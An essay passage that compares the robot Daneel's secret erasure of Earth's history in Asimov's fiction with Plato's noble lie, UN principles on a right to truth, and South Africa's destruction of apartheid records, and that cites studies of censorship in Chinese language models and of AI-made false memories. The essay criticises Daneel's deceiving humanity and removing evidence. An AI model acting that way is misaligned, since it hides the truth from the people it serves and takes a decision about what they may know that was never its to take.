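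In a reply to Rieff, the historian Antoon De Baets argues that people have a right to remember but not a duty. He treats memories as a kind of opinion, which international human rights law protects, so no one may force others to express a memory or adopt a particular view of the past. On this view, the galaxy's people don't have to prove that Earth is worth remembering before they object to what Daneel did. Removing an unread document is not quite the same as forcing someone to give up an opinion, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, on which De Baets relies, also protects the freedom to seek information, which Pelorat had been doing for most of his life.

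### A false past or a blank

Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, contains a famous proposal for managing a people's past. In Book III, Socrates wants to give his ideal city a founding myth, often called the noble lie. Citizens would be told that their upbringing was a kind of dream and that they really grew underground until the earth, their mother, sent them up. They would also be told that the god who made them mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. If a child has a different metal from its parents, the rulers must move it to the right class.

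The myth is meant to make people defend their land, treat one another as family and accept their ranks. Socrates' companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it but thinks their descendants might.

Daneel erases people's past and lets them make up their own stories about it. This is less insulting than Plato's myth, which ranks people by telling some of them that they are made of iron, but the stories people make up can still do harm. Many scholars came to believe that humans evolved separately on different worlds, and the galaxy's people took all the credit for settling it. Daneel is partly responsible for these mistakes because he knew the truth and removed the evidence.

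In Plato's Republic, Socrates hopes to persuade even the rulers to believe his myth. If he succeeded, they would have no secret to protect, whereas Daneel must keep protecting his. Earlier in Book III, Socrates compares useful lies to medicine, which only doctors should give, but the people Daneel deceives don't know that he is acting as their doctor.

One good document could still disprove a myth like Plato's. A blank has nothing in it to disprove.

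AI models now answer many people's questions about the past, and they can leave out parts of it or get them wrong. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, and repeated the test 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less and made more mistakes. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Human censorship rules, rather than a machine's decision about what people should know, probably explain much of this, and users who can reach a foreign model can compare the answers.

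AI can also distort what people remember seeing. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people photographs and later showed each of four groups either the same pictures or AI-altered versions. People who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those memories.

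### A right to the truth

The *Updated Set of Principles for the Protection and Promotion of Human Rights* (Orentlicher, 2005), a set of United Nations guidelines for governments, gives every people an inalienable right to know the truth about past "heinous crimes" and the reasons for them. States have a duty to preserve archives about such crimes so that a people's knowledge of its own oppression does not die out. Principle 14 calls for penalties to prevent anyone from removing, destroying, hiding or falsifying archives, especially when the aim is to protect the culprits.

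These principles would cover the ruin of Earth. They probably wouldn't cover the planet's position or the robots' part in settling the galaxy, because Orentlicher uses "archives" to mean documents about violations of human rights and humanitarian law. Her text doesn't give people a general right to know where their species came from.

Principle 16's national security exception would not cover what Daneel did, even if, as he might argue, humanity's security required secrecy. The exception lets a government keep files from courts and official inquiries, but only in exceptional cases. The law must provide for the restriction, the government must show that it is necessary in a democratic society, and independent judges must be able to review it. Daneel met none of these conditions. The exception also covers only access to files, not their destruction.

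Orentlicher's preamble treats forgiveness as a private act that requires the victim to know who was responsible and the culprit to have admitted it. Daneel admits what he did in the last chapter of *Foundation and Earth*, but only to Trevize and his companions. Trevize can forgive what Daneel did to him, but not on behalf of the people who lost their planet.

### Forty-four tons

South Africa's government destroyed a large part of its own records in the early 1990s, as apartheid, the country's system of white rule, was ending. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission later investigated apartheid's crimes. *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter of its report, concludes that the government was trying to remove incriminating evidence and keep its secrets from the democratic government that would replace it.

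In 1991 the public learned that the National Intelligence Service had destroyed a recording of a 1989 meeting between Nelson Mandela, then still a prisoner, and President P. W. Botha. The State Archives Service objected that its director had not authorised this. The government's lawyers answered that "sensitive" documents were by their nature not archives, so the archives law did not protect them. In June 1993 the Cabinet approved guidelines that allowed every department to destroy such papers. That year, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the intelligence service's headquarters destroyed about forty-four tons of paper and microfilm in six to eight months, partly in a steel company's furnace in Pretoria.

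*They should have destroyed more* (Harris, 2000) is an insider's account by an archivist who worked on the commission's investigation. Harris found that the government had a policy of destroying classified records across all departments since at least 1978, and that the State Archives Service did not discover it until 1991. His findings make it easier to believe that the Second Foundation could fail to notice what was happening in its own library.

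Many records survived the purge, including the minutes of the Cabinet and of the State Security Council. Some files contained one document or none, and the reference numbers of some missing papers matched nothing in the official inventories. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* describes agents who apparently took papers home as "insurance policies". In 1997 the new intelligence agency found trunks of documents about the old government's chemical and biological weapons programme. The programme's former head had left them with an ex-colleague.

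Like the commission, Trevize began with references to missing documents and relied on copies that people had kept for reasons of their own, such as Deniador's ship's log. But the commission began work within a few years of the purge, and it could search buildings and question living witnesses. Trevize didn't know who had taken the documents, so he had nobody to question.

Archives throw away most of what they receive, so a missing document is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. South Africa's archivists estimated that their normal policies preserved about 15 per cent of state records, and some countries keep as little as 1 per cent. Whether destroying records is wrong depends on who chooses them and by what rules. An archivist who discards old tax forms under a published schedule usually has no stake in them, whereas the intelligence service, like Daneel, was choosing which evidence about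 itself would survive.

Officials kept destroying records after apartheid ended. Soggot (1998), in *Apartheid's dirty secrets went up in smoke*, reports that the democratic government's intelligence agency did so until November 1996, when the Truth and Reconciliation Commission was already at work. The loss was the same even though these officials served a far better government than the one before it.

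Asimov doesn't say what the robots did with the documents they took. If Daneel stored them under the surface of the Moon, safe from weather and raiders, he had withheld them rather than destroyed them. He could then have given them to Pelorat when they met there.
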